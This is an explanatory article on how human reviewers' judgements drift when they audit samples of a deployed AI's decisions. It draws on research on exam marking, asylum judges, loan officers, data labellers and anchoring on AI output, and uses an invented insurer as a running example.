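# Drift in human reviewers' judgements when AI decisions are audited by sample

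## What is a sampling-based audit of AI decisions, and what is reviewer drift?

A sampling-based audit is a way to estimate how often an AI system already in use makes wrong decisions. The organisation that runs the system draws a random selection of its decisions, called the audit sample, and people called reviewers judge whether each one was right. The share they judge wrong is the estimated error rate for all the decisions. Reviewer drift is a change over time in how a reviewer, or the reviewers as a group, would judge the same case.

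Drift matters because organisations tend to read audits as a series, this month's error rate against last month's. If the reviewers have grown stricter in the meantime, the rate goes up even though the AI makes no more mistakes than it did. (People who monitor AI systems usually mean something else by "drift", namely a change in the data that reaches the system or a decline in its performance. Both kinds can happen in the same month, which is a large part of the difficulty.)

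### The audit step by step

Take an insurer whose AI decides 20,000 home-insurance claims a month. The insurer and its numbers are invented, but the procedure is ordinary.

At the end of March the insurer draws 400 of the month's decisions at random, so that every decision has the same chance of selection. US insurance regulators have long checked claim files this way. *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14* (2014), a draft of sampling standards from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), illustrates how easily a random draw stops being random. An examiner who avoids the files on the bottom shelf because they are awkward to reach may leave out all the work of one claims handler. A sampling script that skips AI decisions on claims with missing documents would have much the same effect.

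Reviewers then judge each sampled decision against a rubric, a written list of questions that together define a wrong decision. Did the AI apply the right policy terms? Did it take every document into account? Is the sum correct? If any answer is no, the reviewer flags the decision. Deciding whether a customer's photographs were good enough evidence of water damage leaves much more room for opinion than checking a sum, and two conscientious reviewers may differ on it for years without either misreading the rubric.

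In March the reviewers flag 20 of the 400 decisions, so the insurer reports an error rate of 5%. A different sample of 400 would have given a slightly different count, so the figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a margin of 3 points, the NAIC says a sample needs 203 files when about 5% of files contain errors, and 1,067 when half of them do.

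In April the reviewers flag 36 decisions, or 9%. Two samples of this size would seldom differ by 4 points by chance alone, so something has probably changed. The rate is also above the 7% benchmark that the same draft sets for claims handling. Above that benchmark, regulators presume that an insurer's violations are a general business practice. The AI may not be at fault, although the managers will want to know what went wrong with it.

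### Why people, and why only a sample

Testing before release cannot replace this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. After release, the right answers needed to check the AI's decisions are often late, expensive or missing. For example, a customer whose claim the AI wrongly refused may complain months later or never. A person therefore reads the file and supplies the right answer.

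In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, about how deployed systems are built and checked. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Among agents in production or pilot use, 74% relied on human evaluation, 52% relied on an AI judge (a language model that takes the place of a human reviewer), and 39% combined the two. The 74% is a rough measure of dependence on human judgement, not a count of audits, because it also includes users and operators who approve outputs one by one. The interviews in the same study are closer to the insurer's case. Teams that used an AI judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of those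 teams ran an agent that prepares and obtains insurance approvals for clinicians. Practitioners who took part in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly wanted automated evaluation that could grow with the product, but for the time being relied on their own intuition, user feedback and experts.

Auditors check a sample of AI decisions because there are too many to review them all. In *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, Matthew Arthurs imagines an insurer whose workflow grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it adopts AI. The review team doesn't grow to match, so the share it reviews falls from 10% to perhaps 5%. Arthurs worries about the decisions nobody reviews, which is a fair concern for the customers they affect. But the share reviewed hardly matters for estimating an error rate, because the precision of the estimate depends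 on the number of cases. Reviewing 5% of 5,000 decisions means checking 250, which gives a tighter estimate than the earlier 100. A few hundred cases can be enough at almost any volume, provided that the reviewers' verdicts are right.

### Sampling error and measurement error

The 2-point margin on the insurer's 5% covers sampling error, which is the chance difference between the sample and the full set of decisions. Quadrupling the sample halves that margin. Measurement error is the gap between a reviewer's verdict and the truth about the case, and a bigger sample may not reduce it. Reviewers who overlook one wrong decision in five will overlook the same share whether they review 400 cases or 4,000. If they reviewed all 20,000 decisions, there would be no sampling error, but they would still miss a fifth of the wrong decisions.

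Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, put the reviewer into an equation, which they wrote for an audit of an AI that conducts job interviews:

score = state of the AI + reviewer's severity + noise

or, in symbols, *y* = *θ*ₜ + *γ*ᵣ + *ε*. The state *θ*ₜ is how well the AI works in period *t*. Severity, *γ*ᵣ, is how harshly reviewer *r* judges compared with others who see the same cases; its opposite is leniency. Noise takes in the peculiarities of the single case and the reviewer's passing slips. On a quality score like theirs a harsh reviewer pulls the number down, while on an error rate the same harshness pushes it up.

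Averaging over a sample of *n* cases gives

average score = *θ*ₜ + Σ *s*ᵣₜ*γ*ᵣ + average noise

where *s*ᵣₜ is the share of the sample that reviewer *r* judged in period *t*. The variance of the average noise is σ²/*n*, so it dwindles as the sample grows. The middle term contains no *n*. Suppose that one of the insurer's two reviewers flags 5% of decisions, which happens to be the AI's true error rate, and that the other flags 9% of decisions of the same kind. If they split the sample evenly, the audit yields about 7%. A sample four times as large would yield 7% again, with a narrower margin around the wrong number.

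Zhang and Esposito treat each reviewer's severity as constant, so they index *γ* by reviewer but not by period. Reviewer drift is a change in a reviewer's severity from one period to another, and modelling it requires both indices.

Exam researchers use the same equation. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, modelled the quality a marker perceives in a Slovenian school-leaving essay as its true quality plus the marker's bias plus noise. They estimated that one essay in ten would get a score at least 5 points off, on a scale of 50, mostly because of noise. In an audit, bias is likely to matter more. A candidate has only one essay and two markers, so little of the noise averages out. The insurer averages over 400 verdicts, which cancels most of the noise but leaves the effect of how severe the two or three reviewers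 are.

A reviewer who answers "right" or "wrong" instead of giving a score can pass a wrong decision or flag a correct one, and a single severity figure doesn't separate these two errors. Sensitivity is the share of wrong AI decisions that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of correct ones that the reviewer passes. If the sample holds 20 wrong and 380 correct decisions, a reviewer who flags 16 of the wrong ones and passes 361 of the correct ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. These two shares and the AI's true error rate determine the error rate that the audit reports.

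Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the reviewer's criterion, which is how much evidence of error they need before flagging a decision. A reviewer who lowers the criterion flags more of the wrong decisions but also more of the correct ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Colleagues see this reviewer as having become harsher. A reviewer who instead becomes more skilled, for example by learning to read surveyors' reports, may catch more errors without raising more false alarms, which also increases the reported error rate.

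### What could have moved the rate

Five things could have taken the insurer from 5% in March to 9% in April:

- The AI itself. The insurer may have changed a prompt or a model. The vendor may also have altered the model behind an unchanged name, a possibility that Zhang and Esposito could not exclude for the system they studied.
- The case mix, that is, the kinds and difficulty of decisions that reach the audit. An April storm brings in hundreds of roof claims, which are harder to settle than stolen bicycles. The AI handles each kind of claim as well as before and errs more often overall.
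- The rubric. If head office adds a question on whether the refusal letter cites the right clause, decisions that would have passed in March fail in April.
- The individual reviewer's standard. The same person, with the same rubric, now needs less evidence of error than a month ago.
- The roster, which is the set of reviewers at work and the share of cases each one judges. If the reviewer who flags 5% judged everything in March, and the colleague who flags 9% judged everything in April, nothing else has to change.

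A new rubric is recorded in a dated document and a new roster in a staff list, but a shift in one reviewer's standard may show only in the verdicts, and the reviewer may be unaware of it. Comparing reviewers with each other can reveal the shift, but not if they all shift together. Zhang and Esposito concede that in their data, a drift common to all the reviewers would look exactly like a change in the AI.

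### From the next case to the next year

Reviewers' judgements can shift at very different speeds. From one case to the next, the cases a reviewer has just seen can influence the current verdict, which is called the recency effect. After a run of blatant errors, a doubtful decision may look fine by comparison (contrast), or the reviewer may carry the bad impression over to it (assimilation). Anchoring can act within a single case, when a reviewer sees the AI's decision first and stays close to it. Over a session of several hours, reviewers tire or become more practised. Over months, a reviewer's standard can settle at a new level, perhaps through feedback or talk with colleagues, or perhaps because the reviewer has read so many claims that what once looked odd now looks normal.

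The team's average severity can also change suddenly when one reviewer leaves and another starts. This can happen without anyone's judgement changing, so it is not drift in any one reviewer, though it looks much the same on the insurer's chart.

The effect of an influence on the monthly figure depends on how long it lasts. One that lasts for a single case may cancel out over 400 verdicts in random order, but if a reviewer's standard shifts at the start of April and stays there, it affects every verdict in April and May.

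### The origin in exam marking

Much of the research on such shifts comes from examinations, where many markers share the work and a candidate's future may depend on who marks the script. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, cite Starch and Elliott, who reported in 1912 that teachers gave widely varying marks to the same English script. They expected more agreement in mathematics but found less. In classical test theory, which dates from Charles Spearman's work in the same period, an observed score is the sum of a true score and error (X = T + E). The theory combines all error in one term and assumes it is random, so it cannot separately represent a marker who is consistently harsh.

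By 1922 Kingsbury had sorted examiners' effects on scores into severity, halo (a good impression of one part raises the marks for the rest) and central tendency (avoiding the ends of the scale). Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013) discuss these effects in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, a study for the English exams regulator Ofqual. They also ask whether the effects stay stable over time, a question researchers have pursued mainly since 1990.

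The literature has several names for reviewer drift and for the reviewer, who may be called a marker, rater, examiner or annotator. Baird and colleagues reserve "marker-drift" for differences that clearly form a trend, and class erratic ups and downs as inconsistency. Zupanc and Štrumbelj use "rater drift" more broadly, for changes in severity, in reliability or in the use of the scale. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, distinguished several types, including practice and fatigue. The broad sense suits an audit better, because an erratic month distorts that month's error rate even if it isn't part of a trend. It also covers changes other than growing harsher or milder. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied the scoring of a 2002 American exam in English literature and found that some markers'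 accuracy changed as the work went on, while others changed how they used the scale.

Exam marking is an imperfect model for the insurer's audit. Markers grade work of every quality on a scale, whereas the insurer's reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts on decisions that are mostly correct, and they sometimes see the AI's reasons. An audit of a deployed system may also run for years, while most of the earlier drift studies that Zupanc and Štrumbelj reviewed followed markers for three to seven days.

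## How do the cases a reviewer has just seen affect the next verdict?

A reviewer who checks 100 claims in an afternoon judges nearly all of them with earlier claims fresh in mind. Those earlier claims can influence the next verdict in at least three ways, which don't all shift it in the same direction.

### Contrast, assimilation and the gambler's fallacy

Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers has just flagged three clearly wrong refusals in a row. In the fourth case, the AI refused a water-damage claim because the photographs were poor, and a reasonable person could judge that refusal right or wrong.

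After three bad decisions, contrast would lead the reviewer to pass the fourth, whereas assimilation would lead the reviewer to flag it. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens out over a short run, so that a coin that has landed heads several times is due to land tails. A reviewer who thinks this way considers a fourth error in a row unlikely before opening the file, and so leans towards passing the decision. After a long run of passes, the same belief makes the reviewer feel that a flag is due.

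The economist Matthew Rabin modelled the gambler's fallacy as drawing balls from a small imaginary urn without putting them back. Suppose a reviewer expects 5% of decisions to be wrong and the urn holds 20, so exactly one is wrong. After the reviewer passes ten, ten remain, and the chance that the next is wrong seems to be 1 in 10, when it is still 1 in 20. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) extended the model to people who also examine the case in front of them. They combine the mistaken expectation with what the file shows, so the expectation can change the verdict when the file is unclear but matters little when it is clear.

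Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both make verdicts alternate more than the cases warrant, while assimilation makes similar verdicts cluster. Contrast and the fallacy are harder to tell apart, but contrast should depend on how bad the preceding AI decision was, whereas the fallacy in its simplest form depends only on the reviewer's verdict on that decision.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

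Chen and colleagues looked for such patterns among people doing their usual work. If cases arrive in random order and people judge each one only on its merits, one decision should not predict the next.

One study covers 150,357 decisions by 357 US asylum judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in order of filing. Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. That average includes judges who grant asylum to almost everyone or almost no one from certain countries, and these judges showed almost no effect. Among the less extreme judges, the gap reached 3.3 points when the two cases fell on the same day and were of the same type (both started by the applicant, or both by the government). These judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two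 denials, a large difference given the average grant rate of 29%. The effect was stronger when both applicants had the same nationality and weaker among experienced judges.

Nobody knows which of the asylum decisions were correct, but loan decisions can be checked better. In an experiment in India, Cole, Kanz and Klapper had loan officers judge old loan files, knowing which of the loans had performed. The officers saw six files per session, in random order. When their pay did not reward accuracy, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. Among officers with middling approval rates the gap was 23 points, enough to reverse about 9% of their decisions. Paying for accuracy cut the gap to about 5 points in that group. Officers who spent longer on a file were also less likely to alternate between approving and rejecting.

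The design of the loan experiment could have produced some alternation by itself, because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. An officer who noticed this would have had reason to alternate. But the experimenters had told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool, and the officers with the most to gain from spotting the pattern alternated least.

Baseball umpires apply a written standard. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire should call a strike if the pitch crossed a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. A tracking system records where the pitch actually went. Across about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, for pitches in the same place. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones. This is probably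 the most useful of the three results for an audit, because a rubric also leaves some cases borderline.

Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy best explains these results. They could reject some rival explanations with fair confidence. A judge with a private quota, for example, would care how many recent applicants had won asylum and not which of them came last, yet the order mattered. Contrast was harder to exclude. Among judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no reliable difference once the previous decision was held fixed, which counts against contrast. But the researchers' measures of quality were rough, and the decision may be a better record of how good the case had looked. Umpires reacted slightly more strongly to an obvious strike, as contrast predicts. The fallacy may also cause contrast, since someone who expects a weak case may then see one. An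 auditor doesn't need to settle the question, because both mechanisms make a doubtful case more likely to get the opposite verdict from the one before it.

How many verdicts would such alternation change in the insurer's audit? Let *a* be the share of decisions that a reviewer flags, and let *b* be the drop in the probability of a flag when the previous verdict was also a flag. After a pass, the probability of a flag is too high by *ba*. After a flag, it is too low by *b*(1 − *a*). Passes make up a share 1 − *a* of the previous verdicts and flags a share *a*, so the share of verdicts reversed is

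*ba*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *a*)*a* = 2*ba*(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 5% and *b* at the judges' 3.3 points, that comes to about 0.3%, or roughly one verdict in 320. The two terms are equal, so as many passes turn into flags as flags into passes, and the error rate doesn't change. This partly follows from Chen and colleagues' assumption that the overall rate would be the same without the bias. A reviewer who passes 95% of decisions also resembles the extreme judges, who hardly alternated. Alternation therefore looks like a small problem for the insurer's monthly figure, though it could still change the verdict on a doubtful claim.

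### Assimilation among essay markers

In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) found the opposite pattern in a Chinese university entrance examination. A computer distributed 67,500 English essays at random to 88 markers, who scored them out of 20 over five days. For each essay, the researchers counted how many of the marker's previous nine marks were high (16 or more). An essay that followed nine high marks scored about 1.8 points more than a comparable essay that followed none. Nine high marks in a row are very rare, however. In the more ordinary comparison, between four high marks among the previous nine and one, the difference was 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

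Markers varied widely in how much the essays they had just seen affected their next score, and seven of the 88 showed no clear effect. The effect was weaker in more experienced markers and stronger in those who disagreed with their colleagues more often, so that a third person had to score the essay.

Some of this apparent assimilation may instead come from slow changes in a marker's severity. A marker who is generous all afternoon will give high marks to successive essays even if the earlier ones don't influence the later ones. Chen and colleagues warn that such changes raise the correlation, and they adjust for each judge's recent decisions. The model Zhao and colleagues used accounts for a marker's average severity but not for changes in it during the five days.

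Earlier experiments on essays had mostly found contrast. Researchers typically placed the same mediocre essay after good ones or after poor ones and asked untrained people to make a few judgements. Zhao and colleagues infer from other research that assimilation is more likely when the cases resemble each other, when judges feel sure of themselves, and when they lack the motivation or mental energy to compare. These conditions fit an insurance reviewer on the eightieth claim of the day fairly well. If the findings on essays carry over, routine audits may be more prone to assimilation than to contrast.

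### The same video, early and late

Medical schools have studied these effects in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between stations and an examiner at each one scores them on a short clinical task. The examiners see one candidate after another, much as reviewers see one claim after another.

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, describe three earlier experiments in a related setting, the assessment of trainee doctors' consultations. Examiners scored a performance lower after good ones than after poor ones, typically by about 0.6 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). This contrast effect explained 24% of the variance in scores, while consistent differences in harshness between examiners explained 18%. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured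 clinical examinations*, a review, reports that examiners tend to judge by comparison and have little insight into their susceptibility to contrast.

Yeates and colleagues then looked for contrast, and for any change in severity over the session, in a real exam for third-year students at Keele University. Examiners scored live students and, in between, videos of other students at the same station. Some examiners saw a given video among their first eight performances and others saw it later. Each video worked much like a fixed reference case, which stays the same while people judge it at different times, so a difference between early and late scores had to come from the examiners.

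The videos averaged 19.9 points early and 18.6 late on a scale from 6 to 27, so examiners had become harsher (*d* = 0.35). Nearly a quarter of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for 1.3 points to change the result. But when Yeates and colleagues analysed all the exam scores, including those of live students, the downward trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. They suspect that the large differences between live students hid it, and call their finding somewhat tentative.

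No contrast effect appeared. Videos averaged 19.5 after stronger performances and 18.9 after weaker ones. Chance could easily explain this difference, and contrast would have produced the opposite pattern. The effect may have been absent because the preceding students were, on average, only about 3 points better or worse than the video, whereas the experiments had used clearly good and clearly poor performances. The Keele examiners also knew the correct diagnosis and had prompts written for the task, so they may have relied less on comparison. People who vote on chatbot answers in Chatbot Arena show no momentary contrast either, though this doesn't rule out slower changes in their standards. An auditor therefore can't assume that contrast will occur.

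### Harsher, milder or neither

Other exams did not give the same result as Keele, so the Keele result alone is not a good reason for an insurer to expect its reviewers to grow harsher during the day.

McLaughlin, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)*, followed 14 resident doctors through ten stations and found that scores rose by 0.88 with each time slot. The rise was steeper at difficult stations (1.24) than at easier ones (0.52). The researchers had made this comparison to test whether examiner fatigue was the cause, and they concluded that it probably was. The doctors might also have improved as they went along. The two explanations are hard to tell apart unless examiners score the same recording at different times.

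Yeates and colleagues cite an undergraduate exam in which scores fell instead, by 0.14% per station, leaving the last groups about 3% below the first. In *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, Coetzee and Monteiro (2019) found significant drift in one of 228 sets of examiner scores from an exam for internationally educated nurses in Ontario. The examiners had gone through rigorous training in two phases. Coetzee and Monteiro suggest that the training may have helped, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

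In *Gaining an advantage by sitting an OSCE after your peers*, the odds of passing a station rose by 20% a day over five days, and weaker students gained most. Examiners may have become more lenient, but students may equally have heard from friends what to expect.

Any of these results is easy to explain afterwards. Tired examiners might let things pass, or examiners might become more confident about failing candidates as they see more of them. Yeates and colleagues add that several effects could overlap and partly cancel out. None of this would justify a rule such as adding a point to every score given after lunch. An insurer that wants to know how its reviewers' judgements change during a session has to measure the change in its own reviewers.

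In an audit, the recency effect is the influence of the cases just seen, but exam research can use "primacy" and "recency" for the direction in which severity drifts. Coetzee and Monteiro define primacy as the assignment of progressively harsher scores, which favours candidates who come first. Wolfe and colleagues list recency beside primacy, and as its counterpart, recency would mean progressively milder scores, which favour those who come last. The term "DRIFT", short for differential rater function over time, has no settled direction. A summary of the Ontario study describes it as growing leniency through fatigue, yet the one case in the results was a drift towards harshness.

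### Fatigue and practice in data labelling

Labelling data for machine learning is closer to an audit, since workers give one short answer after another. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, reanalysed the answers of 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Mou and colleagues compared each person's first 100 answers with the second 100 and found 18 people whose accuracy had dropped by more than 10 points. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so the images don't explain the drop.

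Eighteen out of 2,571 is less than 1%, but nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks meant to catch careless workers. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse, while another fell to around 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered. Such people hardly affect the average in a crowd of thousands. But the insurer has only two or three reviewers, so one bad afternoon could affect a large part of the month's sample.

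Trained professionals' judgements may also change during a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the specificity of the insurer's reviewers fell by as much, they would wrongly flag about 42 more of the 380 correct decisions in the sample, twice the number of real errors. Reading mammograms differs from reviewing insurance claims, so the size of the drop may not carry over. Mou and colleagues also cite a study in which trainee radiologists' reports departed further from the final versions as the day went on but partly recovered around midday, so the change need not go steadily in one direction.

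A tired reviewer might also stop deliberating and repeat the same answer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured this "autopilot" in three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch, mainly for two of the three people, and agreement between the labellers fell most steeply in the same batches. Autopilot would be harder to spot in the insurer's audit, because when 95% of decisions are right, even a perfectly attentive reviewer passes about 20 in a row between flags.

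Practice can counteract fatigue. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people labelling images became faster as they went on, and their accuracy tended to rise. Most of that gain came from images without barriers. A similar change in an audit could improve specificity and leave sensitivity unchanged, or the reverse, and either would change the reported error rate.

### What random order does and does not cure

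Organisations can at least control the order in which reviewers see cases. Suppose a reviewer correctly flags 4% of claims at the start of a session but becomes steadily harsher and flags 8% by the end, although the claims are no worse. If the insurer's software lists all the theft claims first and then an equal number of roof claims, the audit will show an error rate of about 5% for theft and 7% for roofs. Managers may then look for a fault in how the AI handles roof claims. If the claims were in random order, both rates would be about 6%, apart from sampling error.

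The overall rate is still 6% in either order, but the true rate is 4%. Random order spreads the reviewers' extra severity evenly over the groups of claims without removing any of it. The excess distorts a comparison between months less if the sessions stay alike, because both months then include the same 2 points. If a storm doubles the workload and reviewers work sessions twice as long, the excess may change, and the measured error rate with it.

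Random order has a similarly limited effect on the influence of neighbouring cases. It ensures that no type of claim regularly follows the blatant errors, but reviewers can still be influenced by the previous case. The Indian loan officers alternated their verdicts even though their files were in random order. Where assimilation makes verdicts cluster, the audit's margin of error is also wider than the usual formula gives. A correlation of 0.1 between successive verdicts widens it by about a tenth.

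Contrast could also make reviewers harsher overall. When only 5% of decisions are wrong, almost every doubtful decision follows a string of good ones, even if the insurer shuffles the claims. If reviewers judge by comparison, many of those doubtful decisions will look worse than they would have on their own.

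## How does seeing the AI's decision first affect the reviewer?

The AI's decision on the current case can influence a reviewer, as can the cases they have just seen. If the screen already shows that the AI refused a water-damage claim, and why, the reviewer looks at the photographs with that refusal in mind. This is a form of anchoring, in which a value or verdict seen first pulls the later judgement towards it.

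### The original experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first watched a wheel of fortune being spun to get a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the true percentage was above or below that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

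People can also produce an anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, which had the lower starting point. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little.

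In an audit, the most obvious anchor is the AI's verdict on the case being reviewed. Reviewers may also anchor on an early impression of the AI's accuracy, or on their own verdicts in the first few cases.

### When the anchor is also evidence

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, explain over-reliance on an AI as anchoring. Adjusting away from the AI's decision takes effort, so people stop at the first plausible answer. In their first experiment, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class while seeing an AI's prediction. Workers who had 25 seconds for each student followed the AI's wrong predictions less often than workers who had 10.

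Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that an AI's prediction, unlike the number on the wheel, carries information. The experimenters had told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right in only 58% of the test cases, so anyone who believed them had good reason to follow the AI. In a second experiment, workers with an AI did worse than workers without one when the AI was wrong, but better when it was right. Collins doubts that using information that mostly helps should be called a "bias".

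The objection is a good one when a person has to settle the claim, but it is weaker for an audit, which is meant to measure the accuracy that the reviewer would be taking on trust. Suppose a reviewer believes that 5% of the AI's decisions are wrong, or odds of 1 to 19. The file contains evidence that is four times as likely if the decision is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' rule the odds become 4 to 19, a 17% chance of error, and the reviewer sensibly passes the decision. But among 100 such files about 17 decisions are wrong, and the reviewer passes all of them, so the measured error rate is too low even though each verdict was the best guess available. If the AI has become worse since the reviewer formed that belief, relying on it also makes the audit miss part of the change.

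### How strong the pull is

Psychologists often measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people given advice moved, on average, about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advised one. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The experts became more accurate overall, but they gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. The AI influenced them more under time pressure, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

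The insurer's reviewers can only answer "right" or "wrong", so the pull of the AI's decision shows up in their verdicts only when it changes the answer. This presumably happens mostly in doubtful cases.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of the same 60 AI-generated product adverts with and without an AI judge's findings on screen. With the findings, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two people who reviewed the adverts without the findings marked 26% on average. One of them had also reviewed the adverts with the findings two weeks earlier, and had marked 57% of scenes then, compared with 19% without them.

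The AI judge in that study flags faults, so reviewers who follow it raise the error rate, while reviewers who follow the AI that made the decision lower it. An insurer's error rate could therefore jump in the same week that it adds an AI judge's flags to its review screen.

It is hard to know which of the two rates was closer to the truth. On other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI judge's output, only 26 of the judge's 56 flags were right, so reviewers may have accepted many false alarms. But people also overlook many problems that nobody points out. When the judge had not flagged a product problem, usually only one of the reviewers noticed it. Seeing the judge's findings also made reviewers agree more with each other, so agreement between people who have all seen the same AI output is poor evidence that they are right.

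### Missed errors and needless corrections

Survey organisations have a similar problem when one person checks how another has coded the answers to a questionnaire. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that checkers who could see the first person's code missed at least half of the errors.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of checking with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI. Each of 2,784 online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, with a suggested figure for each table that they had to accept or reject. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make, so they knew which were wrong. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Everyone then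 saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

The workers caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Needless corrections could be just as common, since only 21% of workers accepted one correct figure that depended on a technical distinction. If this carries over to insurance, reviewers will catch a wrong sum far more reliably than a misread exclusion clause.

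Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptical workers rejected more of the correct figures but were more accurate overall, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Fewer than half of the workers had answered the attitude survey, which was held a week before the task. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, but workers rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct value for each one they rejected. Many audit forms probably discourage flags in the same way, because they ask for a written explanation of every flag and none for a pass.

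The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate the errors people missed because of the suggestions from those they would have missed anyway.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before seeing the AI's view. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's score and reasoning for each aspect, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on the five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to count. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed its scores.

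The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. They seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct.

After committing to their own scores, the experts mostly resisted bad advice, but they resisted good advice nearly as much. Their scores became somewhat more accurate on the aspects without planted errors. Part of that gain may have come from a second look, since no group scored the videos twice without the AI. The AI also identified things the experts had missed. For example, one biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

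### First impressions and first cases

The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment formed no strong, lasting impression from the first three figures. They treated the next seven much the same whether the first three had been wrong or correct. They may have examined every figure afresh, or they may have arrived with opinions about AI that three cases could not change. The task was also short, with only ten tables, compared with an afternoon of reviewing claims.

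Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that the order in which people saw an AI's errors affected their trust only if they knew the subject. Their 116 participants reviewed 40 images of insects and similar animals that a simulated AI had labelled, 19 correctly and 21 wrongly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Among those who had studied entomology, participants who saw the errors first trusted the AI less throughout, while those who saw the correct labels first lowered their trust once errors appeared. Novices trusted the AI in either order, apparently because they couldn't recognise its errors.

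Insurance reviewers know their field, so the entomologists are probably the better comparison. However, these were ratings of trust, while Beck and colleagues measured verdicts. A random sample from an AI that is right 95% of the time would also virtually never contain 21 wrong decisions in a row.

There is less evidence on anchoring to one's own first cases. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BiasEye*, distinguish the influence of the earliest applications an admissions reviewer reads from that of the latest, and note that the two may act in the same or opposite directions. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, use "anchoring" for the influence of recent decisions, which is closer to the recency effect. They analysed decisions by 117 reviewers at a US graduate programme and found that the longer it had been since a reviewer last accepted someone, the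 weaker the support for the reviewer's next decision from a model that ignored the order of the files.

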